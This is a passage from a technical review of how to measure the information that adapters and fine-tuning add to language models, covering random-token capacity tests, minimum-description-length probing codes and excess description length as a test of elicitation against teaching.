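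The language-modelling experiment also shows how easily budgets can be mismatched. Hazan and colleagues compare the 900-million-weight network, with 3.6 million adapter parameters, to a fully trained network of about 3 million weights, and find that the large random network predicts text much better. They describe the two as having comparable numbers of trained parameters, but training also changed the large network's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or word piece. The adapters take up about 7 megabytes of the 109-megabyte file needed to share the trained network, and nearly all the rest is embeddings. The entire small network fits in 5 megabytes.

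### Measuring capacity with random tokens

Matching budgets by information instead of parameters requires knowing how much information an adapter can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) provides a method for measuring this, which is to train on random tokens. When a model trains on ordinary text, it can shorten the codelength of a sentence either by memorising that sentence or by getting better at the language. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model that compresses a random sequence below its original length must have stored information about that sequence.

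Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. The amount a model memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter with a different method. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra 16 bits held no retrievable information.

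Tan and colleagues applied the method to adapters. Each training sequence consists of 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a list of 2,048. One such token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carries 704. If $\ell(x)$ is the codelength of sequence $x$ under the adapted model, the adapter has memorised

$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ 704 - \ell(x)\bigr) \ \text{ bits}$$

of it. A sequence whose codelength has fallen to 104 bits counts for 600. The adapter's capacity is the largest total of $m(x)$ over training sets of different sizes.

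A pretrained model starts at a disadvantage on this measure because its training on language leads it to assign very low probability to random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, needs 1,068 bits to encode an average sequence. An adapter has to remove the excess 364 bits before the formula counts any bits as stored in it.

Most of the measurements use a base model with 2.2 million parameters, which Tan and colleagues pretrained on Wikipedia text and which was small enough for them to train adapters on for a long time. They first checked that the total number of memorised bits levels off as the training set grows. A rank-16 LoRA with 197,000 parameters memorised 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences, the same from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192, although the largest set contained 5.8 million bits. Sequences that the adapter had not trained on gained less than 0.25 bits each, so the memorised bits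 were specific to the training set.

Measured capacity also depends on training length, since an adapter that is still learning has not reached its limit. Tan and colleagues measured capacity at several training lengths between 16,000 and 256,000 steps. For each length, they copied the run 80% of the way through and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero over the remaining steps, so that every measurement came from a complete training schedule. For full fine-tuning and the LoRA adapters, the measurements at 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% below the final ones, and the last doubling of training still added 2% to 7%. The ranking of these interventions was the same at every length, so it is more reliable than the individual capacity figures.

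These are the readings at 256,000 steps, with the totals they imply:

| Intervention | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8,750,000 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 117,500 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,200 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 74,800 |
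| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,400 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 6,900 |

The figure for full fine-tuning is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision, which suggests the two sets of measurements are comparable. LoRA adapters hold less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Their capacity grows faster than their parameter count as rank increases. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by almost 23.

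### Equal counts, unequal budgets

Four of these interventions have between 36,000 and 39,000 parameters each, so their budgets match by the usual standard, but they hold different amounts of information. The adapter on the MLP matrices, which process each token position separately, holds about 117,500 bits, while the soft prompt holds about 7,000. The rank-1 LoRA holds four times as much as the soft prompt with a third as many parameters.

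If an MLP adapter produces an ability and a soft prompt of the same size does not, the soft prompt may have had too little capacity. The result therefore doesn't establish that the MLP adapter taught the ability, or that the ability is latent but prompts cannot reach it. Capacity differs even between the two kinds of LoRA. An attention adapter would need about 58,000 parameters to hold as much as the MLP adapter, which means rank 12 or 13 instead of 8. Any figure per parameter, including excess description length per parameter, therefore depends partly on where the parameters are.

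A plausible reason MLP adapters store more than attention adapters is that they directly change the activations at the position where the model is about to make a prediction. An attention adapter works through weighted averages over earlier positions, which seems a clumsier way to store an arbitrary token. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where adapters of about 410,000 parameters each stored 2.27 bits per parameter on the MLP matrices and 0.53 on attention. But when Tan and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the MLP adapter stored about as much as before and the attention adapter stored nothing, so the low attention figure may reflect the optimiser as much as attention itself.

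The soft-prompt figure needs similar caution. It comes from a single run on 64 sequences, and it was still rising faster than the others, from 0.15 to 0.19 bits per parameter over the last two doublings. The sequences contained about 45,000 bits, so the amount of data was not what limited the figure. Tan and colleagues also cite a proof that, for some transformers, the length of soft prompt needed to memorise a dataset grows only roughly as the square root of the number of tokens in it. So there may be far better soft prompts that gradient descent fails to find. This hardly matters when comparing two trained interventions, because the evaluator's soft prompt will also come from gradient descent.

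### One missing number in a random network

Tan and colleagues next kept the adapter at rank 16 and changed the base model. They used three small models with the same architecture: the one pretrained on Wikipedia, one pretrained on an artificial sequence of symbols, and one with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the Wikipedia model, 2.13 on the artificial-sequence model and 0.71 on the random one. Pretraining on Wikipedia thus appears to let an adapter store nearly four times as much information.

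The real cause was much duller. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. In the random model, the output layer's numbers were so small that no token's logit could exceed about 3.8, while the other 2,047 logits stayed near zero. The highest probability the model could give any token was therefore about

$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2047} \approx 2\%.$$

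A token with a 2% probability has a codelength of about 5.5 bits, so the adapter could save at most half of each token's 11 bits, however well it had memorised the sequence. The pretrained models had learned larger output weights, which allowed logits of about 18 and 27.

This cap would still have allowed about 3.6 bits per parameter on the training set. The adapter fell far short even of that, presumably because a token gets near the maximum only if the final activations point almost exactly in its direction.

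Tan and colleagues then added a single trainable number that multiplies all the logits. With it, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model, 2.96 on the Wikipedia model and 2.69 on the artificial-sequence model. The extra parameter raised the adapter's total on the random model from about 140,000 bits to 635,000. The parameter takes up only 32 bits, so it cannot contain the additional 495,000. Those bits came from the training sequences, and the parameter let the adapter store them.

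Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the five kinds of LoRA in the table. The attention adapter stored 31% more on the random model with adjustable logits than on the Wikipedia model, and the others stored 2% to 7% more. They suggest that a pretrained model's confident predictions about language may make random data harder to store.

A matched-budget control can therefore fail for a trivial reason. So can the comparison with random starting weights that would help to interpret intrinsic dimension. If the random network fails, the evaluator needs to know that it could have expressed the right answers and that the learning rate suited it. Otherwise the evaluator may credit pretraining for a difference that one well-chosen scale factor would have removed. Hazan and colleagues mostly avoided this scale problem because they trained the output layer along with the adapters.

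Together, their results and those of Tan and colleagues show that an adapter can hold about as much random data on a random network as on a pretrained one, but is far worse at recognising flowers or predicting text on the random network. Pretraining evidently helps with these tasks in some way other than increasing the adapter's capacity.

### What a capacity figure rules out

An adapter's capacity limits how much arbitrary information it can supply. The answer key for the test of 5,000 French words contains 50,000 bits. An intervention with a capacity of only 7,000 bits, like the soft prompt, cannot contain the key, so if it takes a model from guessing to a nearly perfect score, most of the answers must have come from the frozen model. An MLP adapter with the same number of parameters could hold two copies of the key, so the same score would not show whether the answers came from the adapter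 or the frozen model.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a more exact account of what stored bits can and cannot explain. Let $Q$ be the answers to new questions and $Z$ the fine-tuned weights. They prove that the average codelength that fine-tuning saves on $Q$ is

$$I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss}.$$

The term $I(Q;Z)$ is the information that the weights store about the answers, and it cannot exceed their capacity. The second term, which Chlon and Huang call prior repair, measures how far the frozen model's predictions $p_0$ are from the true overall distribution of answers $P_Q$. The decoding loss is the stored information that the model fails to use.

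Prior repair alone can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers. Suppose 1,000 questions have yes-or-no answers, split evenly, but the frozen model tends to begin with some other word and gives "yes" and "no" a probability of only 1/64 each. Encoding each answer then takes 6 bits. Training that only teaches the model to say "yes" or "no", with equal probability, reduces this to 1 bit. That saves 5,000 bits in total without teaching the model which answer is correct for any question. Chlon and Huang use the same reasoning to explain why examples with random labels can still improve a model's performance. Such examples convey the format and the set of possible labels.

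Whether the adapter's capacity limits the saving on the remaining 1,000 bits depends on the kind of answers. If someone chose them at random for this training set, the adapter has to store them, so its capacity is a limit. If they are facts that would be the same in any training set, the formula counts them as prior repair too, and even an adapter with very little capacity can produce a very large saving in codelength.

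The capacity limit is usually too high to be of much use unless the adapter is very small. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 80 million bits (10 megabytes) of random data, enough for 1,600 copies of the French answer key. Training can use far less than the full capacity. In their experiments on addition, supervised fine-tuning left only about 200 bits specific to the training examples in an adapter with 2.2 million parameters.

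Even then, this is not a proof, because the measured figures are lower bounds on what an adapter could hold. A better optimiser or longer training might store more. The only strict upper limit is the size of the file. At 32 bits per parameter, the soft prompt takes up more than a million bits, which is more than enough for the answer key. The claim that the prompt cannot contain the key is based on how little gradient descent has stored in such prompts so far.

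The evidence also comes mainly from very small models; the largest that Tan and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000, with no sign of levelling off. On three Pythia models, the figures after 16,000 steps were only 0.73 to 1.32.

Some runs on larger training sets gave a capacity of zero, although the adapter had learned something. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with 6,400 sequences, training reduced the codelength of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. But it had not brought the codelength of any training sequence below 704 bits, so the formula gave zero.

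## Minimum description length codes, from probes to fine-tuning

An adapter's capacity is only an upper limit, and training on a real task may use a small part of it. One way to estimate that part, based on the principle of minimum description length (MDL), is to calculate how many bits it would take to send the task's labels to someone who already has the inputs, including the bits needed to convey the trained classifier. Researchers have used this method mostly on probes, the small classifiers that Hewitt and Liang tested with random tags.

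Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units scored nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, because accuracy measures only how well the trained probe predicts, not how many examples or how large a probe it needed. A codelength that includes both the labels and the probe is much longer if the probe has to learn each word's tag separately than if the activations already separate nouns from verbs.

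### Sending the probe, then the labels

Suppose the sender has the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$, and the receiver has only the inputs, which for a probe are the frozen model's activations. If both had the trained probe $p_\theta$, the labels would take $-\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. But the receiver cannot train the probe without the labels, so a two-part code sends the probe's weights first:

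$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A larger probe may shorten the code for the labels, but it lengthens the code for the probe's weights. At 32 bits per weight, a probe with a million weights takes 32 million bits to encode, far more than the 166,000 bits needed to encode 50,000 labels with ten possible values without any probe.

Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. The variational code takes advantage of this by describing each weight as a range. Sender and receiver agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training then produces a posterior $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be precise and wide for the rest. The codelength is

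$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Bigl[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Bigr].$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$ is the net number of bits it takes to send weights drawn from $\beta$ to a receiver who expects $\alpha$. Suppose the prior $\alpha$ for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, sending the weight takes about 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation of $\beta$ to 0.01 raises this to about 6.6 bits. A weight whose distribution stays at the prior takes no bits. Training minimises the total bits for the weights and labels, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

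### Sending the labels in blocks

The prequential code, also called the online code, never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the training procedure and a random seed, and then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels, treating all $K$ possible values as equally likely.
2. Both parties train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with that probe's predictions, and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy.
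4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until none are left.

If $\theta_s$ are the weights learned from the first $t_s$ labels, and the last block ends at $t_S = n$, the codelength is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}\bigl(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\bigr).$$

As an invented example, take 1,600 words with four possible tags, and compare real tags with random ones:

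| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Real tags, bits per label | Real tags, total | Random tags, bits per label | Random tags, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.90 | 190 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.50 | 300 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.90 | 360 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.40 | 320 |
| **1,600** | | | **620** | | **1,370** |

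Suppose that after training on all 1,600 labels, both probes need 0.2 bits per label. They predict equally well, but the random tags took 750 more bits to send because the probe learned them more slowly. Sending either set of labels with its finished probe would take 320 bits. The excess over that, 300 bits for the real tags and 1,050 for the random ones, roughly measures how much each probe had to learn.

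### How the codes compare on images

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated how many bits each code needs for the training labels of two image collections:

| Code | Handwritten digits (60,000 labels) | Small photographs (50,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally likely | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600,000 | over 428,000,000 |
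| Two-part, random subspace | over 9,280 | over 92,800 |
| Variational | 22,200 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The subspace figures are the intrinsic dimensions that Li and colleagues measured, 290 and 2,900, multiplied by 32 bits. They leave out the bits that the labels would still take once the receiver had the network. (The variational figure for digits is 24,100 in the paper's text and 22,200 in its table.)

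The prequential code needs only 0.07 bits per digit label, and the network used to produce it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. On the photographs, the network with the shortest prequential code reached 93.3% accuracy, against 66.5% for the one with the shortest variational code. This gap is odd because variational training directly minimises the variational codelength, whereas the prequential code uses ordinary training. Blier and Ollivier suspect that the optimisation is imperfect or that their simple family of posteriors, which treats the weights as independent, fits badly. Changing the prior made little difference.

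There was no theoretical reason to expect such short codes either. For a well-behaved statistical model with $d$ parameters, the codelength for $n$ labels approaches the unavoidable randomness of the labels plus $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. With a million parameters and 60,000 labels, the second term is nearly 8 million bits. Neural networks don't satisfy the formula's assumptions, and their parameter counts are evidently a poor guide to how many bits they need to learn a task.

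By contrast, no code can be expected to compress random labels. Short messages can cover only a small fraction of the possible label sequences, so a given code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on a random sequence. The adapters in Tan and colleagues' experiments memorised hundreds of thousands of random bits, but sending such an adapter would take about as many bits as it saves on the data.

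With the prequential code, a large network may overfit the first few blocks and predict the next one worse than chance, and the total codelength then takes many more labels to recover. This weakness matters for fine-tuning on small datasets. The best network for photographs was beating chance after about 1,000 labels, but its cumulative codelength stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000. Switching between several models as the data grows largely solves the problem.

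### Similar accuracies, different codelengths

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. They used ELMo's activations for about 950,000 training words, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Treating all tags as equally likely would take over 5 million bits. Their results, with codelengths in thousands of bits, were:

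| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random | Prequential code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because an embedding identifies a word without its context. The random tags depend only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "run" also depends on the sentence. Even so, the random tags take 64% to 75% more bits to encode than the real ones. On layer 1, they take more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

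The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs, because its training removes unnecessary units. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. The random tags had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their codelengths differed clearly across five seeds.

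They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embeddings were random, on a larger tagging dataset. The prequential codelength was 192,000 bits for layer 1 of the trained model, 294,000 for the random copy, and 462,000 for the embeddings alone. Compared with the embeddings alone, the random copy saved 62% as many bits as the trained model, presumably because even random weights mix in some information about neighbouring words. Crediting the trained model's whole saving to pretraining would therefore considerably overestimate the effect of pretraining.

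The two codes mostly agreed in these experiments but not in Blier and Ollivier's, perhaps because Voita and Titov used a different variational method. An exception is deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random copy than for trained ELMo (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the prequential code is clearly shorter for trained ELMo (55,000 against 65,000). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents these two codes as the standard methods, so it is worth checking that a comparison holds under both.

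### The answer can change with more labels

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that a codelength describes a particular dataset, and that the ranking of representations can reverse as the dataset grows. ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest prequential code with 461 labels for the tagging task (885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1), but the longest with 474,838 labels (92,403 nats, against 52,649).

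Their theoretical example shows why. Each input is a string of random bits, say 100, and the label records whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the whole string, and another is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time. With the single bit, each label always takes 0.47 bits to encode. With the whole string, an ideal learner needs one bit for each label it cannot yet deduce, and after 100 such labels it can deduce all the rest. The single bit therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the whole string does after that. Writing down the hidden selection also takes exactly 100 bits.

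Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the bits above a baseline. In its basic form, the baseline is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Since this is usually unknown, they also define a version with a chosen target loss $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \bigl[L(i) - \varepsilon\bigr]_+,$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new data after training on $i$ labels, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. In the invented tagging example, a target of 0.2 bits gives the real tags a surplus of 300 bits. Another 1,600 labels at 0.2 bits each would add 320 bits to the ordinary codelength and nothing to the surplus.

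If the probe never reaches the target, the calculation gives only a lower bound. With 461 labels and a target of 0.1, there was too little data to get more than a lower bound for any ELMo layer. With the full dataset, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 nats for layer 2, but the probe on layer 0 still did not reach the target.

The ranking now depends on the target instead of the dataset size. In the example with 100 bits, a target of 0.5 bits per label favours the single bit, which meets it at once. A target of 0.4 favours the whole string, because the single bit can never meet it and so has an infinite surplus. This is still an improvement because the evaluator must state what counts as success. For fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues point out that the lowest achievable loss is rarely known and data is limited, so their excess description length subtracts the trained model's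 test loss instead.

### Is the excess the length of the model?

Blier and Ollivier suggested interpreting the excess in the prequential code as the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to define a simple model as one that a network learns from few examples.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) explains why using the excess to estimate the model's length is only a heuristic. The excess is the difference between two codelengths, each of which may be longer than the shortest possible code. If the subtracted codelength is too long, the excess can be too small, so it is not an upper bound on the model's length. The heuristic also doesn't guarantee that one could rebuild the model from such a short description in a reasonable time.

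*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) describes a code that transmits a model. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of a student model, which generates candidate training samples from shared random numbers. The sender also has a teacher model, usually one being trained on real data, and uses it to choose which candidate the student trains on. The sender transmits only that candidate's index, which takes roughly $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ bits, where $Q$ is the teacher's distribution and $P$ the student's. If the two distributions match, the student can train on the first candidate, so even a long text takes almost no bits to send. A prequential code would need bits for every unpredictable word in that text.

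For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, and was also well below the prequential excess. Finzi and colleagues found that the excess is usually several times larger than the requential estimate, although the two correlate well across datasets. The excess is therefore better for ranking tasks than for estimating how many bits a model learned. The requential code is also limited because it describes only the student, not the teacher, and never gets shorter when the student forgets something.

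*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the excess bounds a kind of description length under one condition. Yang and colleagues subtract the final model's codelength for the training labels themselves from the prequential codelength, and call the difference the prequential regret. On average, the regret is at least the number of bits needed to pick out the trained weights from all those that the same procedure could have produced on the same inputs with different labels. The condition requires the trained model to give the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer from its weights alone. It fails if the model underfits, or if it has memorised the labels so thoroughly that they can be inferred from its weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly for real networks, and a large adapter trained for many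 passes over a few hundred demonstrations might well violate it.

### When a short code implies generalisation

A valid code for a model does limit how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. For an error rate between 0 and 1, a standard result used by Qiu and colleagues says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

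where $L$ is the model's codelength in bits and $n$ the number of independent training examples. The parties must fix the code before seeing the data. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 26-byte adapter, the size Morris and colleagues trained, can do at most 8.6 percentage points worse on new data. For a 1,000-byte adapter the limit is 53 points, and for a megabyte the formula rules out nothing.

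The evidence that prequential regret tracks generalisation is empirical. Across 540 image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the gap between training and test performance. An estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss. They also derived a generalisation bound, but it includes the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. That number of bits is so large that the bound, as stated, never rules out the model getting every test example wrong.

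These results concern new data from the same source as the training data. A short code may describe a shortcut that fails on data from other sources. Marty and colleagues propose that a network trained on $N$ labels learns the predictor with the smallest sum of its description length and $N$ times the extra bits it needs per label. If a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while the real rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1, the network would learn the shortcut when $N$ is below 2,250.

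They tested this on images of digits in which colour also predicted the label, but only in the training data. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. In other tests, networks trained on still more data switched from shape to watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape in the training data but did not predict it elsewhere. The dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the sizes predicted from codelengths. By the same logic, fine-tuning on a few hundred multiple-choice questions might teach a model that the longest option is usually correct, which would raise its score on any test with the same flaw.

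Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex rules before fine-tuning begins. If it cut the real rule in the example from 1,000 bits to 300, that rule would give the shorter total description after 500 labels instead of 2,250. This comes close to defining latent ability by description length, but their experiments used networks with random starting weights, so they did not test the effect of pretraining.

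### What sender and receiver already share

Applying the prequential code to an intervention requires few changes. The shared starting point is now the frozen model, so its predictions determine the code length of the first labels. Donoway and colleagues sum the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it, over one pass through the data, instead of retraining on each block. An ordinary training log already records these losses. The total varies somewhat with the order of the examples, so comparisons should use the same order or average over several.

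The receiver already has the inputs, the architecture and the training recipe, so the codelength doesn't count them. For example, it leaves out useful facts in a chemistry dataset's questions and worked examples in the prompts. The adapter's size affects the codelength only by changing how quickly training reduces the loss.

The recipe can contain knowledge too. Blier and Ollivier obtained their shortest code for the photographs with batch normalisation and data augmentation. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, which builds in the assumption that the alterations don't change the label. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task. A training program that contained the 50,000-bit French answer key would reduce the codelength of the labels to almost zero. A standard recipe with a few adjusted settings adds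 only a few bits.

A poor training recipe causes the opposite error, since slow learning makes the code longer even if the frozen model has everything the task requires. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the learning algorithm, and suggest combining several. Their example with the hidden selection of bits shows how large the effect can be. A learner that solves the labels as a system of equations needs 100 bits in total, while a neural network trained by gradient descent, which is known to do badly on such problems, might keep needing nearly one bit per label however long it is trained.

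## Excess description length as a test of elicitation against teaching

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL) as a way to tell elicitation from teaching. Their idea is that a model with a latent ability needs to absorb very little from the training data, while a model without it has to absorb a lot. EDL leaves out the part of the labels' prequential codelength that learning cannot save. For example, if experts disagree about some answers, those answers stay partly unpredictable, and the codelength keeps growing after the model has nothing left to learn.

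Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the frozen model and $\theta^*$ the weights when training ends. If $\ell_i$ is the codelength of label $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average codelength on held-out examples, then

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The sum is the prequential codelength, and the second term is what the codelength of $n$ fresh labels from the same source would be under the final model. On a graph of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the first-pass training curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

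### Sending a fine-tuned model as a list of labels

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the result. Bob already has the frozen model, the inputs and the exact training recipe, including the random seed. Alice sends him the labels by the prequential code, starting from the frozen model's predictions, and Bob trains his own copy on them as they arrive. This way she doesn't have to send the new weights, which might take billions of bits.

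Once Bob has the last label, he can make the same extra passes over the data as Alice without another message from her. Extra passes therefore leave the first term of EDL unchanged. If they lower the test loss, EDL goes up, because the model has extracted more information from the same labels.

When Bob gets new questions from the same source, he still needs $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits to learn each answer. EDL is the rest of Alice's message, the part that helps his model predict answers it has not seen. The protocol requires labels to send, and Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and other kinds of post-training would need further theory.

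### A fast learner and a slow one

An invented example shows how the numbers behave. A model answers yes-or-no questions, and after training on $i$ examples its loss on a new one is

$$0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-i/t} \ \text{ bits.}$$

The model's loss starts at 1 bit, the codelength of a coin flip, and cannot go below 0.1 bits. The number $t$ sets how slowly the model learns. It trains for one pass through 1,000 examples.

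With $t = 10$, the losses in the first pass add up to about 109 bits. The final test loss is almost exactly 0.1 bits per label, so 1,000 new labels would take 100 bits, and EDL is about 9 bits. With $t = 300$, the losses in the first pass add up to 361 bits and the final test loss is 0.132 bits per label, so EDL is about 229 bits.

Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss instead of the final test loss. Over the same 1,000 examples, it is again 9 bits for the fast learner but 261 bits for the slow one, which still makes avoidable errors at the end of training. Those errors would add 32 bits to the codelength of 1,000 new labels. The surplus includes these 32 bits, but EDL excludes them because the model has not learned what would remove them. If further training passes lowered the test loss to 0.11, EDL would rise to 251 bits.

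A low EDL can also have causes that have nothing to do with latent ability:

| Learner | Loss before training | Loss after training | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns fast ($t = 10$) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9 bits |
| Learns slowly ($t = 300$) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 229 bits |
| Barely learns ($t = 30{,}000$) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 15 bits |
| Could already do the task | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3 bits |

The model that barely learns has almost as low an EDL as the one that learns fast. Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same area to measure how much structure a dataset contains. They note that this area is small both for random data, where the loss never falls, and for simple data, where the loss falls at once. Donoway and colleagues therefore describe elicitation as a low EDL relative to the improvement in capability.

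They also prove an identity that connects EDL to the improvement. If $\bar{L}$ is the model's average expected loss on new data during the first pass, then

$$L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)] = \bigl(L(\theta_0) - \bar{L}\bigr) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}]}{n}.$$

For the fast learner, the improvement is 0.9 bits per question, of which EDL accounts for only 0.0095. The identity shows that EDL is a lower bound on the improvement if training never makes the model worse, because the term in brackets then cannot be negative. Donoway and colleagues instead describe EDL as an upper bound. In elicitation, nearly all of the improvement is in the bracketed term, because the model is already good for most of the first pass.

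### What the theorems require

Expected EDL cannot be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Each example's loss is recorded before the model trains on it, so on average it equals the model's loss on new data at that step. Expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the model's expected loss before the step minus its expected loss at the end of training. The condition holds, for instance, with small learning rates on smooth losses, or if the evaluator stops training before the model overfits. It can fail when the learning rate is too large or training continues well past the best stopping point.

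A single measurement may still be negative because of noise, and noise is a bigger problem for elicitation than for teaching. Donoway and colleagues show that the variance of EDL grows in proportion to $n$ if the test set is large enough, so the error in total EDL grows with more data even though the error per example shrinks. Suppose the loss on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, and the evaluator tests the fast learner on 1,000 questions. The standard error of its EDL is then about 13 bits, more than the 9 bits the evaluator wants to measure. With 50 training examples and 10,000 test questions, EDL is still about 9 bits, but the error is about 2 bits.

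The paper proves that the difference per example between EDL and surplus description length goes to zero with unlimited data, provided the test loss approaches the lowest achievable loss. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that EDL converges to the surplus, because the total difference can still grow. For example, if the test loss with $n$ examples exceeds the lowest achievable loss by $1/\sqrt{n}$ bits, the difference per example falls from 0.01 bits at 10,000 examples to 0.001 at a million, but the total difference rises from 100 bits to 1,000.

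EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues prove this by comparing gradient descent at two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. If both runs end at the same test loss, the slower run has higher losses along the way, and so a higher EDL. The 9 and 229 bits in the invented example could likewise come from training one frozen model on the same data, once with a good learning rate and once with a bad one. An evaluator who saw only the 229-bit result might conclude that training had taught a new ability.

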